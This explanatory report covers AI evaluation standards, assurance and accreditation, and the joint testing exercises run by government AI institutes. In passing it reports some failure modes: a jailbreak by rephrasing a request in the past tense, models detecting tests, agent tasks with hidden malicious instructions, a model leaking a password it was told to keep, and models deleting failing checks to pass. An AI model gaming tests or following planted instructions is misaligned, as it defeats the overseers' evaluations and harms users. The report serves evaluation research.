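# Standards and transparency for AI evaluation, and their use in national assurance schemes

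## From a test score to an assurance that another country accepts

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model or system can do, tends to do, or refuses to do. Developers evaluate their models before release, and government institutes and private firms also run tests. Many of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, such as 500 questions and an answer key. Companies and governments rely partly on the results when they decide whether a model is fit for release. Because developers offer the same model in many countries, a regulator often has to judge a model by tests that others ran elsewhere, using methods they chose themselves.

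### The evaluation gap

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review that drew on more than 100 experts, describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they perform in the real world. It gives three reasons. First, many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are meant to measure. In a multiple-choice test, for instance, a model can reach the right answer by a shortcut. Second, scores are a poor guide to behaviour in use. In one experiment the report cites, models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Third, testers cannot foresee every way a model will fail. Researchers have got past a model's safety training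 just by putting a harmful request into the past tense. Models have also become better at telling a test from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence than it used to be.

In mid-2026, OECD.AI, a policy site run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), published *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, which gives its authors' views rather than the organisation's. The article accepts the diagnosis and adds an economic argument. It says countries will continue to disagree about whether testing should be voluntary or compulsory, but similar tests across countries would make it cheaper for companies to work across borders and easier for newcomers to enter the market. Its five steps are to balance standard tests with tests adapted to local languages and uses, test throughout a system's life, increase the supply of qualified examiners,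 fit tests to each company's place in the supply chain, and consult widely when developing the tests.

Standardisation, though, addresses a different problem from the one Bengio and colleagues raise. If every country adopts the same test and the test predicts behaviour badly, regulators will have comparable numbers and still not know what the model will do. Local adaptation also makes results harder to compare, since a test in Swahili on Kenyan law and a test in French on French law no longer measure the same thing. A regulator needs a sound test and, separately, institutions that can get its result accepted in other countries.

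An invented case shows how much has to be in place before a test score can become an assurance that another country accepts. A developer announces that "model M scores 83% on a safety test". M refused 415 of the test's 500 requests for help with crimes. In another country, a regulator must decide whether hospitals may use a chatbot that runs on M.

### Making the number readable

The regulator cannot use the figure without knowing what it measures. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten government members, calls this the "measurement construct" in its guide for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), and asks evaluators to define it precisely and in advance. "Safety" is too vague. "Refuses to help with serious crime" is better, and it raises the question of construct validity, which is whether the test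 measures what it claims to measure. M might refuse any message that contains the word "overdose", including a nurse's, and score well for the wrong reason. The average also hides which 85 requests M went along with, and 83% would be a terrible result if they concerned nerve agents rather than shoplifting.

Weak constructs are common in AI benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 benchmarks from leading machine learning and natural language processing conferences. Of the articles reviewed, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested. They singled out alignment benchmarks, with targets such as "harmlessness", as a frequent case. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured its target.

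The regulator also needs the evaluation protocol, meaning the testers' choices of items, prompts, settings, tools, number of attempts and scoring. These choices affect scores. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compared four widely used software packages for running one simple benchmark, a set of 198 science questions. No two used the same prompt, and their default settings for randomness in the model's answers ranged from 0 to 1. When Epoch AI varied prompts and settings for a single model, the model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%, though with so few questions that spread could be due to chance. These choices matter more in tests where the model works as an agent. On a popular coding benchmark, changing only the scaffold (the software that gives the model its tools and instructions) shifted the score of GPT-5 by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%.

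So if a second laboratory reports 76% for M, the regulator needs both protocols to tell whether M has changed, the laboratories tested differently, or one of them made a mistake. Evaluators commonly disagree even when they cooperate. A full protocol gives another team a chance to reproduce the result by following the same steps. It also shows how much effort the testers put into elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's best performance. The International Network warns that tests without elicitation can badly underestimate what a model can do. If nobody tried rewording the 415 requests that M refused, the 83% may lack external validity, meaning that it may not hold under real conditions, where people rephrase.

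All this has to reach the regulator in a report. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian AI Safety Institute asks evaluators to specify why they developed a test, what aspect of the model or system it examines, which risks or opportunities it concerns, and to what contexts the results apply. From such a report, the regulator would learn that M's test covered crime, not the medical advice that hospitals would want to know about. Without one, readers will tend to assume that a "safety test" covers whatever danger they have in mind.

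But the Canadian institute also argues for "selective disclosure", according to the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the paper. It says evaluators should withhold details such as chemical and biological test sets or working methods for defeating safeguards. Publishing these details could help an attacker, and test items that leak into training data spoil the test. The regulator will therefore never see some of the evidence and will have to trust someone who has seen it.

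### Models, systems and organisations

The announcement concerns a model, meaning the trained network alone, but the hospitals would be using a system, meaning the model together with its tools, prompts, safeguards and interface. A test of one can make the other look safer or more dangerous than it is. For example, a filter around M might stop most of the 85 requests that M let through, while a connection to patient records could create dangers that no test of the model alone would reveal.

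An assessment can also cover the organisation that develops a model or system. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that tests of models and systems, however rigorous, cannot settle every claim about safety, because risk also comes from computing hardware and from how a company makes decisions. A developer may fail to stop thieves from copying a model that passed every test, or may use a dangerous model internally without releasing it. They call judging the whole from one component an "abstraction error". An audit of M's developer would examine who can delay a release, how the company protects the model's files, and whether it follows its own safety policy.

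The objects are easy to confuse in practice, because certificates seldom list what they don't cover. ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known international standard for certifying organisations that work with AI, covers a company's management system, which means its policies, responsibilities and routines for handling AI. M's developer could hold that certificate whether M refused 83% of the requests or 8%.

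### Who tested, and what counts as a pass

If the developer ran the test itself, the regulator has only the developer's word for the result. Standards bodies have settled terms for who carries out an assessment, set out in ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020). First-party assessment is done by the organisation that provides the product, second-party assessment by someone with a user's interest in it, such as a purchaser, and third-party assessment by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product. An assessment by a consultant whom the developer controls is still first-party.

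In AI, "third-party evaluator" usually means, more loosely, an organisation that tests or audits a developer and is not owned or governed by it. Brundage and colleagues report that developers can still substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work, and that they usually grant access to non-public information through bespoke contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. They propose remedies including disclosure of financial ties, standard terms of engagement, and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors. Evaluators also need to be competent. A fully independent evaluator can still use a broken scaffold, and the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) records that British firms have trouble finding people with the full mix of technical, legal and governance skills.

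Even a flawless test by a trustworthy evaluator doesn't establish whether a score of 83% is good enough. Standards can help answer that question. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026) quotes the usual definition of a standard as a document, "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. Some prescribe a test method but leave the pass mark to others, so a product "tested according to the standard" has not necessarily met any pass mark.

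In conformity assessment, an evaluator uses testing, inspection, audit or certification to show whether a product or organisation meets set requirements. Certification is a third party's formal statement that the requirements have been met. When the developer makes the statement itself, ISO/IEC calls it a declaration. Assurance is a broader term for assessing a claim about an AI system against stated criteria and telling others how far they can rely on it.

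For general-purpose AI, the criteria are the least developed part of the chain. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for checking, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), governments' laws and guidelines converge on naming the kinds of test they want but not on stating thresholds. M's developer can therefore choose the test, set the pass mark and announce a pass, and a certifier who disputed the result would have no agreed criteria to certify against.

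A test result can also go out of date. If the developer updates M a week after the test, the 83% applies to a model that hospitals no longer use. Ordinary product schemes deal with this by repeating the checks, which is called surveillance, and by suspending or withdrawing certificates. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and want the findings to lapse automatically when those conditions change.

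### Vouching for the evaluator, at home and abroad

The foreign regulator has probably never heard of the laboratory that tested M. The usual solution is accreditation, a formal finding by an authorised body that a laboratory, auditor or certifier is competent and impartial. The accreditation body assesses the laboratory rather than M, and only for the kinds of work the laboratory applied to be accredited for. Without accreditation, each regulator has to investigate each laboratory or rely on its reputation.

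Little accreditation exists yet for AI assurance. In September 2025 the UK government counted over 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market, but found that no existing certification of competence in AI assurance came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service. It judged the market too immature to get the full benefits of accrediting assurance firms. UKAS has since been developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. This would cover auditors of management systems, not laboratories that test models. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors, overseen by an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The Dubai International Financial Centre adopted an accreditation and certification framework in 2026, and bills in Kenya and Nigeria would have a regulator accredit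 AI auditors.

Mutual recognition is an agreement by which countries accept each other's test results or certificates. It commonly works through accreditation bodies, which assess one another and then treat the laboratories that the others have approved as equivalent to their own. On 1 January 2026 Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated took over this work from two older international networks, the International Accreditation Forum and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation. UKAS sums up the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) presents the older networks as ready-made infrastructure for AI, but says that somebody must first extend them to cover it.

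Without such an agreement, M's developer pays for a new test in every country, and countries without laboratories of their own must rely on the developer's claims or do without the model. With an agreement, the regulator would be accepting only that a competent laboratory obtained 83% by a known method, and could still set its own pass mark at 95%. If the test had poor construct validity, recognition would only spread a misleading number to more countries.

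### Who does what

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write international standards through committees of national standards bodies. Their joint AI committee is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, and Lane notes that relatively few of its projects have been about measurement. CEN and CENELEC do similar work for Europe, including standards to support the EU's AI Act. None of these bodies tests models or enforces the law.

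The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance that later standards often draw on. In early 2026 it sought comments on draft guidance for benchmark tests, and wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. Government AI institutes such as CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute test models and work on testing methods. Regulators can use their findings as evidence, but the findings are not certificates.

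Private evaluators and auditors do some of the same testing, funded by clients or charitable money. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, describes their role as confirming a developer's claims, using independent methods, and supplementing the developer's expertise "where appropriate", which leaves much to the developer. The Center for Democracy and Technology, in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people.

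Developers run their own tests and hold most of the information that others need. They know what data went into a model, what safety problems came up in training and how the model did on internal evaluations. Bengio and colleagues observe that much of this remains undisclosed.

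## Joint tests by government AI institutes

A regulator who accepts a foreign laboratory's score assumes that another competent laboratory would get roughly the same score. Government AI institutes tested that assumption in three joint exercises, published in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. They worked through the International Network, which began in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

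The group was first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its present name, shortened to NAAIMES, around a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. Britain, whose AI Security Institute goes by UK AISI, became its coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explains that the new name came with a focus on the science behind evaluation. The American role has varied. The US institute helped lead the pilot exercise, but the United States is not listed as a participant in the third. CAISI then hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST (2026) wrote that CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" as the Network's discussions went on.

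The models in these exercises date from mid-2025 or earlier, so their scores do not show what AI can do now. The institutes treated the scores as secondary and concentrated on what went wrong in the testing.

### The pilot

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) used familiar public benchmarks, including two on which good models already scored near the maximum, because it wanted to study the testing process. The teams met weekly and recorded their choices as they went.

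| Institute | GSM8K (%) | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | Prompting on SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later 96.2 | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

GSM8K consists of school maths word problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples before each question and had it reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight examples. Singapore's first score was still more than six points below the American one.

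The cause was how the software read the answers. A model that reasons step by step writes out its working, and a program then has to find the final number and compare it with the answer key. This can fail in two ways that deny credit to a model that solved the problem. Testers cap the length of an answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the cap cuts the model off before its conclusion, the program finds no answer or picks up a stray number from the working. The model may also finish but write its answer in a form the program cannot read, such as "$18.00" where the program expects "18".

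The teams shared their code and output logs, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to output parsing and token limits. After the fixes, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the fixes added about 83 correct answers with no change to the model. The British score stayed 1.6 points below the American one. That difference is about two standard errors, which is on the edge of what chance would explain.

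The disagreement over SQuAD 2.0 was of a different sort. The model answers questions about a passage, including some that the passage doesn't answer, so that testers can see whether it makes something up. The score, called F1, rewards overlap with a reference answer. Precision is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. If the reference is "Marie Curie" and the model writes "It was Marie Curie who discovered radium", recall is perfect but precision is two words in seven, so a correct answer gets an F1 of 0.44. When the passage holds no answer, the model earns credit only by declining to answer.

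A score like this depends heavily on whether the prompt clearly specifies the answer format and when to decline. The American team spent extra time optimising its prompt and gave prescriptive instructions, while the British team gave basic instructions and no examples. The American team's score was more than nine points higher. Its prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the comparison can't show how much each difference contributed.

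The British score on SQuAD 2.0 describes the model with little elicitation, and the American score describes it with more. Neither score was a mistake, and which one a regulator needs depends on what it wants to know. The Network's answer was to report the spread of scores across prompting strategies. Its members also discussed registering experiments in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results.

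Only the American institute ran the pilot's last benchmark, which covers fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the institute had given the model worked examples in English for every question, which may have lowered its scores in the other languages.

### Ten languages and an automatic grader

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which addressed the language problem. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) reported the first results, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reported the full results. The institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English and Telugu. They used up to 699 prompts per language,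 covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to override a model's instructions.

This time Singapore ran the test in every language on its own open-source toolkit, Moonshot, instead of each institute building the test separately. The other institutes graded the answers in the languages they knew. Australia and Japan reran the Mandarin and Japanese tests on their own set-ups, but Vij and colleagues do not report how closely the two sets of scores matched, so the exercise is mainly evidence about translation and grading.

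Translation often changed a prompt's meaning. One English prompt was a request for help to "forge" someone's handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that just means "copy". Another prompt tested whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in *The Waste Land*. Canada's Cantonese grader pointed out that the poem had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so the model had no reason to refuse. The Canadian institute also translated Japanese prompts into Telugu by way of English, so any error in the English version carried over into the Telugu.

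The models sometimes answered in a different language from the question. One replied to half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English. In Telugu, graders marked some answers as harmless because they were unrelated to the question or too garbled to follow. This is a problem of construct validity, because a model that cannot understand a dangerous request gets the same mark as one that understands it and refuses.

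Grading thousands of free-text answers by hand takes a long time, so testers often use another language model as a judge. Vij and colleagues compared such a judge with human graders. Their grades differed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, most often in Japanese (18.9%), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%).

A judge that rarely disagrees with human graders can still miss many unacceptable answers, as Japan's detailed figures show. Human graders found 81 unacceptable answers among 400 from one model, and the judge caught 41 of them. Among 400 answers from the other model they found 30, and the judge caught 11. It never rejected an answer that the humans had accepted. The judge agreed with the humans on whether an answer was acceptable for 90% of the first model's answers and 95% of the second's. But it missed about half of the first model's unacceptable answers and nearly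 two-thirds of the second's. With the judge alone, the first model's score would have been 90% instead of 80%.

The judge erred most often on answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful help anyway. It could also miss obvious failures. In one French test, the prompt contained a password, "Delta012", that the model was supposed to keep secret. The model replied that it could not reveal the password but could remind the user that it was not "Delta012". The judge recorded that the model had kept the password secret.

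Human grades are an imperfect standard. Korea's four reviewers disagreed considerably and sometimes changed their minds, while Farsi and Telugu had one grader each. The Cantonese grader read the written guidelines as accepting an answer that explained how to fake a video of a public figure if it included a warning, but graders elsewhere failed such answers. The graders could also see the judge's verdicts as they worked, which probably pulled their grades towards the judge's. If so, the true rate of disagreement with the judge was higher than the measured rate.

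### Testing agents

The third exercise tested agents, which are models that plan and use tools to carry out a task. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* summarised it in July 2025, and the full report, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), followed in January. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. This strand tested two agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email and file search. Depending on the language, the larger, closed model passed about 33–57% of the tasks and the smaller, open one about 14–35%.

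These pass rates are hard to interpret because a "pass" meant different things in different tasks. When the user asked for something harmful, the agent passed by refusing outright. Other tasks were innocent but hid a malicious instruction, for example in a file the agent had to read. The agent passed these if it did the job and ignored the instruction. In a third group, the request was innocent but vague or risky, and the agent passed if it completed the task safely or asked for clarification.

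An agent could therefore fail an innocent task without doing anything unsafe, because it couldn't get a tool to work. This happened in around 30% of innocent tasks in English. Incompetence could also improve an agent's results. Canada's Farsi team found that the agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, and thought this was likely because they were worse at following instructions in Farsi. The team expects the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they improve. France's team found a single overall pass rate extremely difficult to interpret, and recommended a separate rate for each kind of task.

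The results were also noisy. Singapore ran each combination of model and language once. With 156 tasks, a pass rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, so the best and worst languages did differ, but many of those in between may not have. The report's national chapters give three different English baselines for the larger model, with pass rates of 57.1%, 59.5% and 60%, and the report does not reconcile them. Most institutes graded their own language, so a poor result may reflect a strict grader rather than an unsafe agent. In the second exercise, Vij and colleagues traced more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote, but Seah and colleagues give no comparable figure for agents.

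This time the institutes tried two judge models. One disagreed with human graders in about 23% of cases on average (15–36% depending on the language), and the other in about 28% (23–41%). Both were more lenient than the human graders in most languages, but stricter in Mandarin. Some of the errors were basic. In one task, the user asked the agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classified the request as innocent.

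A judge's errors can also cancel out, leaving a plausible overall pass rate. Japan's team compared one judge with the team's own graders on English tasks. For one agent, the judge's pass rate was 16 percentage points too high on openly malicious requests and almost 40 points too low on tasks with a hidden instruction. These errors largely offset each other in the combined rate.

Disagreement was higher than in the second exercise, but the two aren't directly comparable because the models and tasks were different and the organisers now kept the judge models' verdicts off the graders' main worksheet. UK AISI concluded that judge models could not yet reliably replace people in grading agents. Newer judge models may do better, but a tester would have to show this by comparing their grades with human grades in the relevant languages and tasks.

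### Which settings matter

UK AISI led the exercise's other strand, which measured how much an agent's score depends on the test's settings. The British, Australian and EU teams ran two open models, called E and F in the report, on two sets of computer-security puzzles, Cybench (40 professional-level puzzles) and Intercode (79 easier ones). Each model got ten attempts at every puzzle. The teams then changed one setting at a time and estimated its effect with a statistical model that accounts for differences in puzzle difficulty.

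The choice of benchmark affected the results far more than any other factor. In the baseline runs for the prompt changes, Model E solved about 68% of Intercode tasks and 11% of Cybench tasks, so a claim that it "solves most security puzzles" could be true or badly wrong depending on the benchmark.

Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, affected only one of the models. Seah and colleagues report in their results section that Model E got worse as temperature rose, but in their key findings they name Model F, and UK AISI repeats this in its summary. The detailed data point to Model E, whose Intercode score fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures. Model F ran with two additional settings that rule out unlikely words, and these may have protected it. In the fraud and leakage strand, Korea tried eleven temperatures on a different model and found no significant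 effect.

Extra attempts at each task reduced the uncertainty in the scores up to about the fifth attempt and barely reduced it after that. This is roughly what statistical theory predicts. If a test has n tasks with k attempts at each, the variance of the average score is roughly B/n + W/(nk), where B measures how much the tasks differ in difficulty and W measures how much the outcome varies between attempts at the same task. More attempts shrink only the second term, so once that term is small, a tester who wants more precision needs more tasks.

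One attempt, however, is too few. On 39 of the 79 Intercode puzzles, Model E succeeded in some attempts and failed in others, and the same was true of Model F on 45. The result of a single run was therefore partly luck for about half of the benchmark. This is a reason for caution about the fraud and leakage results, which came from single runs.

Of the settings the teams varied, only temperature had a statistically significant effect. What the teams changed explains most of the apparent conflict with the pilot, where small choices moved scores by five to ten points.

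The token limit in the pilot was tight enough to affect the scores. In the security tests, the teams started at 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and doubling the limit made almost no difference because scores had nearly stopped rising before one million. A much lower limit would have mattered a great deal, since the Intercode scores climbed steeply up to about 150,000 tokens when the teams simulated smaller budgets. The removal of tools was also a mild change. The teams took away the agents' direct access to Python but left it installed on the machine, and the agents started it from the command line.

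A finding of no significant effect also does not mean there was no effect. On Intercode, Model E's average fell from 67.5% to about 62% or 63% under two alternative prompts, and one of the prompts lowered Model F's from 56.5% to 50.8%. These drops are about as large as the GSM8K gap that the pilot teams spent weeks tracking down. That gap stood out clearly because GSM8K has more than a thousand questions. Sets of 40 and 79 puzzles were too small for a gap of that size to stand out, and Seah and colleagues acknowledge that their confidence intervals were wide.

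The pilot's warning still applies, and the third exercise also showed that differences shrink when institutes start from the same working set-up. The Network had already noticed this in the second exercise, where agreeing on prompts and software in advance saved the teams much of the time they had earlier spent reconciling results.

However, everyone who uses shared software inherits its faults. One Intercode puzzle included an instruction to open "encrypt.txt" when the file was called "encrypt.py", which caused four failures in ten attempts. A keyword search found signs of faults in the test environment in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. Three laboratories that run the same package can agree closely on a score that is too low. The pilot teams found their errors because they had worked separately and got different answers.

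### After the third exercise

The Network does not appear to have published a fourth joint exercise. It published a guide for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. The closest thing to a successor is a joint test by Korea and Singapore, which provides the most direct evidence so far on whether two institutes get the same result when they test agents.

Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) describes the design. The institutes agreed on 11 office and customer-service scenarios, such as handling a refund or setting up a new employee's accounts. Each institute used its own software to run three models ten times per scenario. They checked every run against a list of conditions for doing the job correctly and protecting sensitive data.

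| Model | Runs fully correct and safe: Singapore | Runs fully correct and safe: Korea | Correctness conditions met: Singapore | Correctness conditions met: Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (larger, closed) | 39.4% | 8.2% | 85.1% | 73.2% |
| B (larger, open) | 13.6% | 2.9% | 68.3% | 58.5% |
| C (smaller, open) | 2.1% | 0% | 33.5% | 7.1% |

Both institutes ranked the models in the same order, but Singapore's headline figure for the best model was almost five times Korea's. The institutes attribute the gap to differences in set-up and in the scaffold around the models. Both used a language model to play the user, and it sometimes invented details of the task. The full report, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), describes cases in which the simulated user began to behave like an agent and offered to help the agent under test.

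The scoring rule then magnified the gap. A run counted as fully correct and safe only if it met every condition, and a task could have as many as 15. An agent that meets each of ten conditions 85% of the time, independently, will meet all ten in about 20% of runs. At 75% per condition, it will do so in about 6%. For Model A, the institutes were only 12 points apart on correctness conditions and 5 points apart on safety conditions. A regulator could reasonably have relied on either institute's results to choose the best model, but a rule that a model must be fully correct and safe in, say, 30% of runs would have passed Model A in Singapore and failed it in Korea.

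The two institutes had also tried to make the judge model's work easier by replacing broad questions with narrow factual ones. For example, they asked whether an email disclosed an API key, a kind of password for software, rather than whether it disclosed sensitive information. People then checked a tenth of the runs. They disagreed with the judge on 6% of correctness results in Singapore and 7% in Korea, but on 18% of safety results in each country. A common error was to count it as a leak when an agent read sensitive data but didn't send it to anyone.

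## NIST and international guidance on automated evaluations

The joint exercises showed that capable teams can get different scores on the same benchmark because of small choices in set-up. In 2026 two bodies published guidance on making and recording those choices. NIST released a draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2), on 30 January. The International Network followed with a list of agreed practices in February and a longer guide in July. Both bodies' guidance covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers.

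The guidance is voluntary. NIST wrote its draft mainly for technical staff at organisations that build, deploy or test AI, but hoped that procurement officers and other readers of test reports would use it too. NIST took comments until 31 March 2026 and does not appear to have issued a final version by early December. NIST's CAISI news list shows none, and the Network's July guide still links to the January draft.

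### Choosing what to measure

NIST divides an evaluation into three stages. In the first, before anyone runs a model, evaluators should record what ability they want to measure and how they will use the result, according to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026). They then choose benchmarks and note whether each one measures that ability directly or is only a proxy for it. For example, a hospital that wants a chatbot to summarise patient notes might find no benchmark for that task and use a medical licensing exam instead. The hospital should then state that the exam score is a proxy.

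NIST considers automated benchmarks best suited to tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time. Arithmetic qualifies, as does code that can be checked with tests. Benchmarks work less well for subjective questions, changing situations, and work that a person and a model do together.

NAAIMES gives outside testers a longer checklist for this stage. They should read some of the test items and check that the questions are neither too easy nor too hard to distinguish between the models. They should also look for a baseline, such as the score of human experts, because a score of 10% may be poor on one test and strong on another. The Network also warns that evaluators who want automated grading will tend to pick abilities that a machine can grade, and may end up measuring a substitute for what they care about.

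Small evaluators cannot follow every item on such a list. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice for them from France's institute, INESIA. INESIA suggests deciding first whose decision the test will inform and what result would change that decision, then starting with light tests and running deeper ones only if the light tests find something.

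### Running the test

The second stage begins with the protocol. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists the four principles that NIST set for it: comparability, external validity, cost control and performance optimisation, which is NIST's name for elicitation. These principles can conflict. Smith reports that NIST regards internet access as an especially important choice. A model with web access may find a benchmark's answers online, so evaluators have a good reason to block it. But if customers will use the model with web search, testing it without web search won't show how well it works for them.

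NIST then covers running the test, tracking the results and debugging. NAAIMES covers the same steps for outside testers. It advises them to start with small runs to catch faults, keep full logs of what the model and any judge model wrote, and record the model version, the settings, the exact version of the test code and the company that served the model. The company matters because several may host the same open model, and one may store the model's weights at lower precision or allow shorter inputs, which can lower the score even though the model's name hasn't changed. NAAIMES also suggests comparing a few early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large gap.

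Some scores are too high because the model found a loophole. A model asked to repair a program may delete the failing check, or find a solution file left on the machine. Testers can catch this by reading transcripts. If there are thousands, they can use another model to scan them, provided they compare a sample of its findings with human labels.

### When prompts may differ

The Network's February list came out of its meeting in San Diego. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the consensus as preliminary and as reflecting many of CAISI's efforts, including the 800-2 draft. Because NIST helped to write both the list and its own advice, the agreement of ten members does not independently confirm that advice. The list also included open questions, and by July the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes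 had each published a paper on one of them.

The July guide adds most on elicitation. NAAIMES recommends that scoring always be comparable, with the same criteria, grading guide and graders for every model. Otherwise, a gap between two models' scores may only reflect differences in grading. Prompts and settings may vary between models if the aim is to measure the best each can do.

Whether evaluators should give every model the same prompt depends on the purpose of the evaluation. One model may answer best when told to reason step by step, and another when given a short instruction. Giving both the short instruction would compare the second model's best performance with something less than the first's. An evaluator who wants to know whether either model could help someone build a weapon needs to see each at its best, and so should use a different prompt for each. A company that will put one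 fixed prompt into its product should test both models with that prompt, because abilities it doesn't bring out are of no use to the company.

Both parts of the rule are hard to apply. Using the same grader for every model does not guarantee fair grading, since judge models in the joint exercises performed better in some languages than in others. The Network therefore wants testers to check any judge model against human grades on a representative sample. Allowing prompts to differ also means that a developer could spend a month tuning prompts for its own model and an hour on a rival's. The Network wants testers to record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results, so that readers can judge whether each model got a fair test.

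Tuning also biases scores upward, because a tester who tries many prompts and reports the best score is partly reporting luck. Suppose a model would get 80% of questions right in the long run with each of ten prompts. On a set of 100 questions, chance typically moves a score by about four points either way. If the ten scores varied independently, the best of them would average about 86%. In practice the bias is usually smaller, because scores on the same questions tend to rise and fall together.

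NAAIMES calls tuning on the same items that produce the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. To avoid this, it recommends dividing the test items into three sets that do not overlap. Testers use an exploratory set of perhaps two to five items for first experiments, then try out prompts and settings on a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items. The remaining 20–30% form the evaluation set, which testers do not use until tuning is over. The reported score comes only from this set.

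The split makes scores on a small benchmark much less precise. Out of 100 questions, it leaves about 25 for the final score. If the model gets 21 of them right, its score is 84%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 94%. The Network says in a footnote that its percentages are a rule of thumb and that testers can use a smaller share of a very large benchmark for tuning. Testers with a small benchmark have to tune on fewer questions, accept the wide interval or write more questions.

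The rule for combining several attempts at a question also changes what the score means. Under pass@k, a model gets credit if any of k attempts succeeds. A model that succeeds in 30% of independent attempts at a task would score 30% if its attempts are averaged, but 97% under pass@10. The average describes what an ordinary user gets from one try, while pass@10 is more relevant for an attacker who can try ten times and recognise a success.

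### How many questions a comparison needs

In the third stage, evaluators analyse the results, share details of the test and make claims no broader than the evidence supports. According to Smith, NIST wants them to publish a confidence interval or standard error with each score. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would include the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests.

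Suppose two models each answer 100 questions, and the first gets 83 right and the second 87. The 95% intervals from the Wilson formula, a common method for percentages, run from about 74% to 89% and from about 79% to 92%. The difference between the models isn't statistically significant. Many readers would conclude this from the wide overlap between the intervals, but overlap is not itself a significance test.

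To test a difference, an evaluator needs the uncertainty of the difference. If each model answered its own separate set of questions, the standard errors (SE) combine like this:

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

The standard error of the difference is always smaller than SE₁ + SE₂, which roughly determines whether the two intervals touch. So two intervals can overlap a little even when the difference is significant. In the example, the two standard errors are 3.8 and 3.4 points, and the standard error of the difference is 5.0, which is larger than the four-point gap. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 43% of the time.

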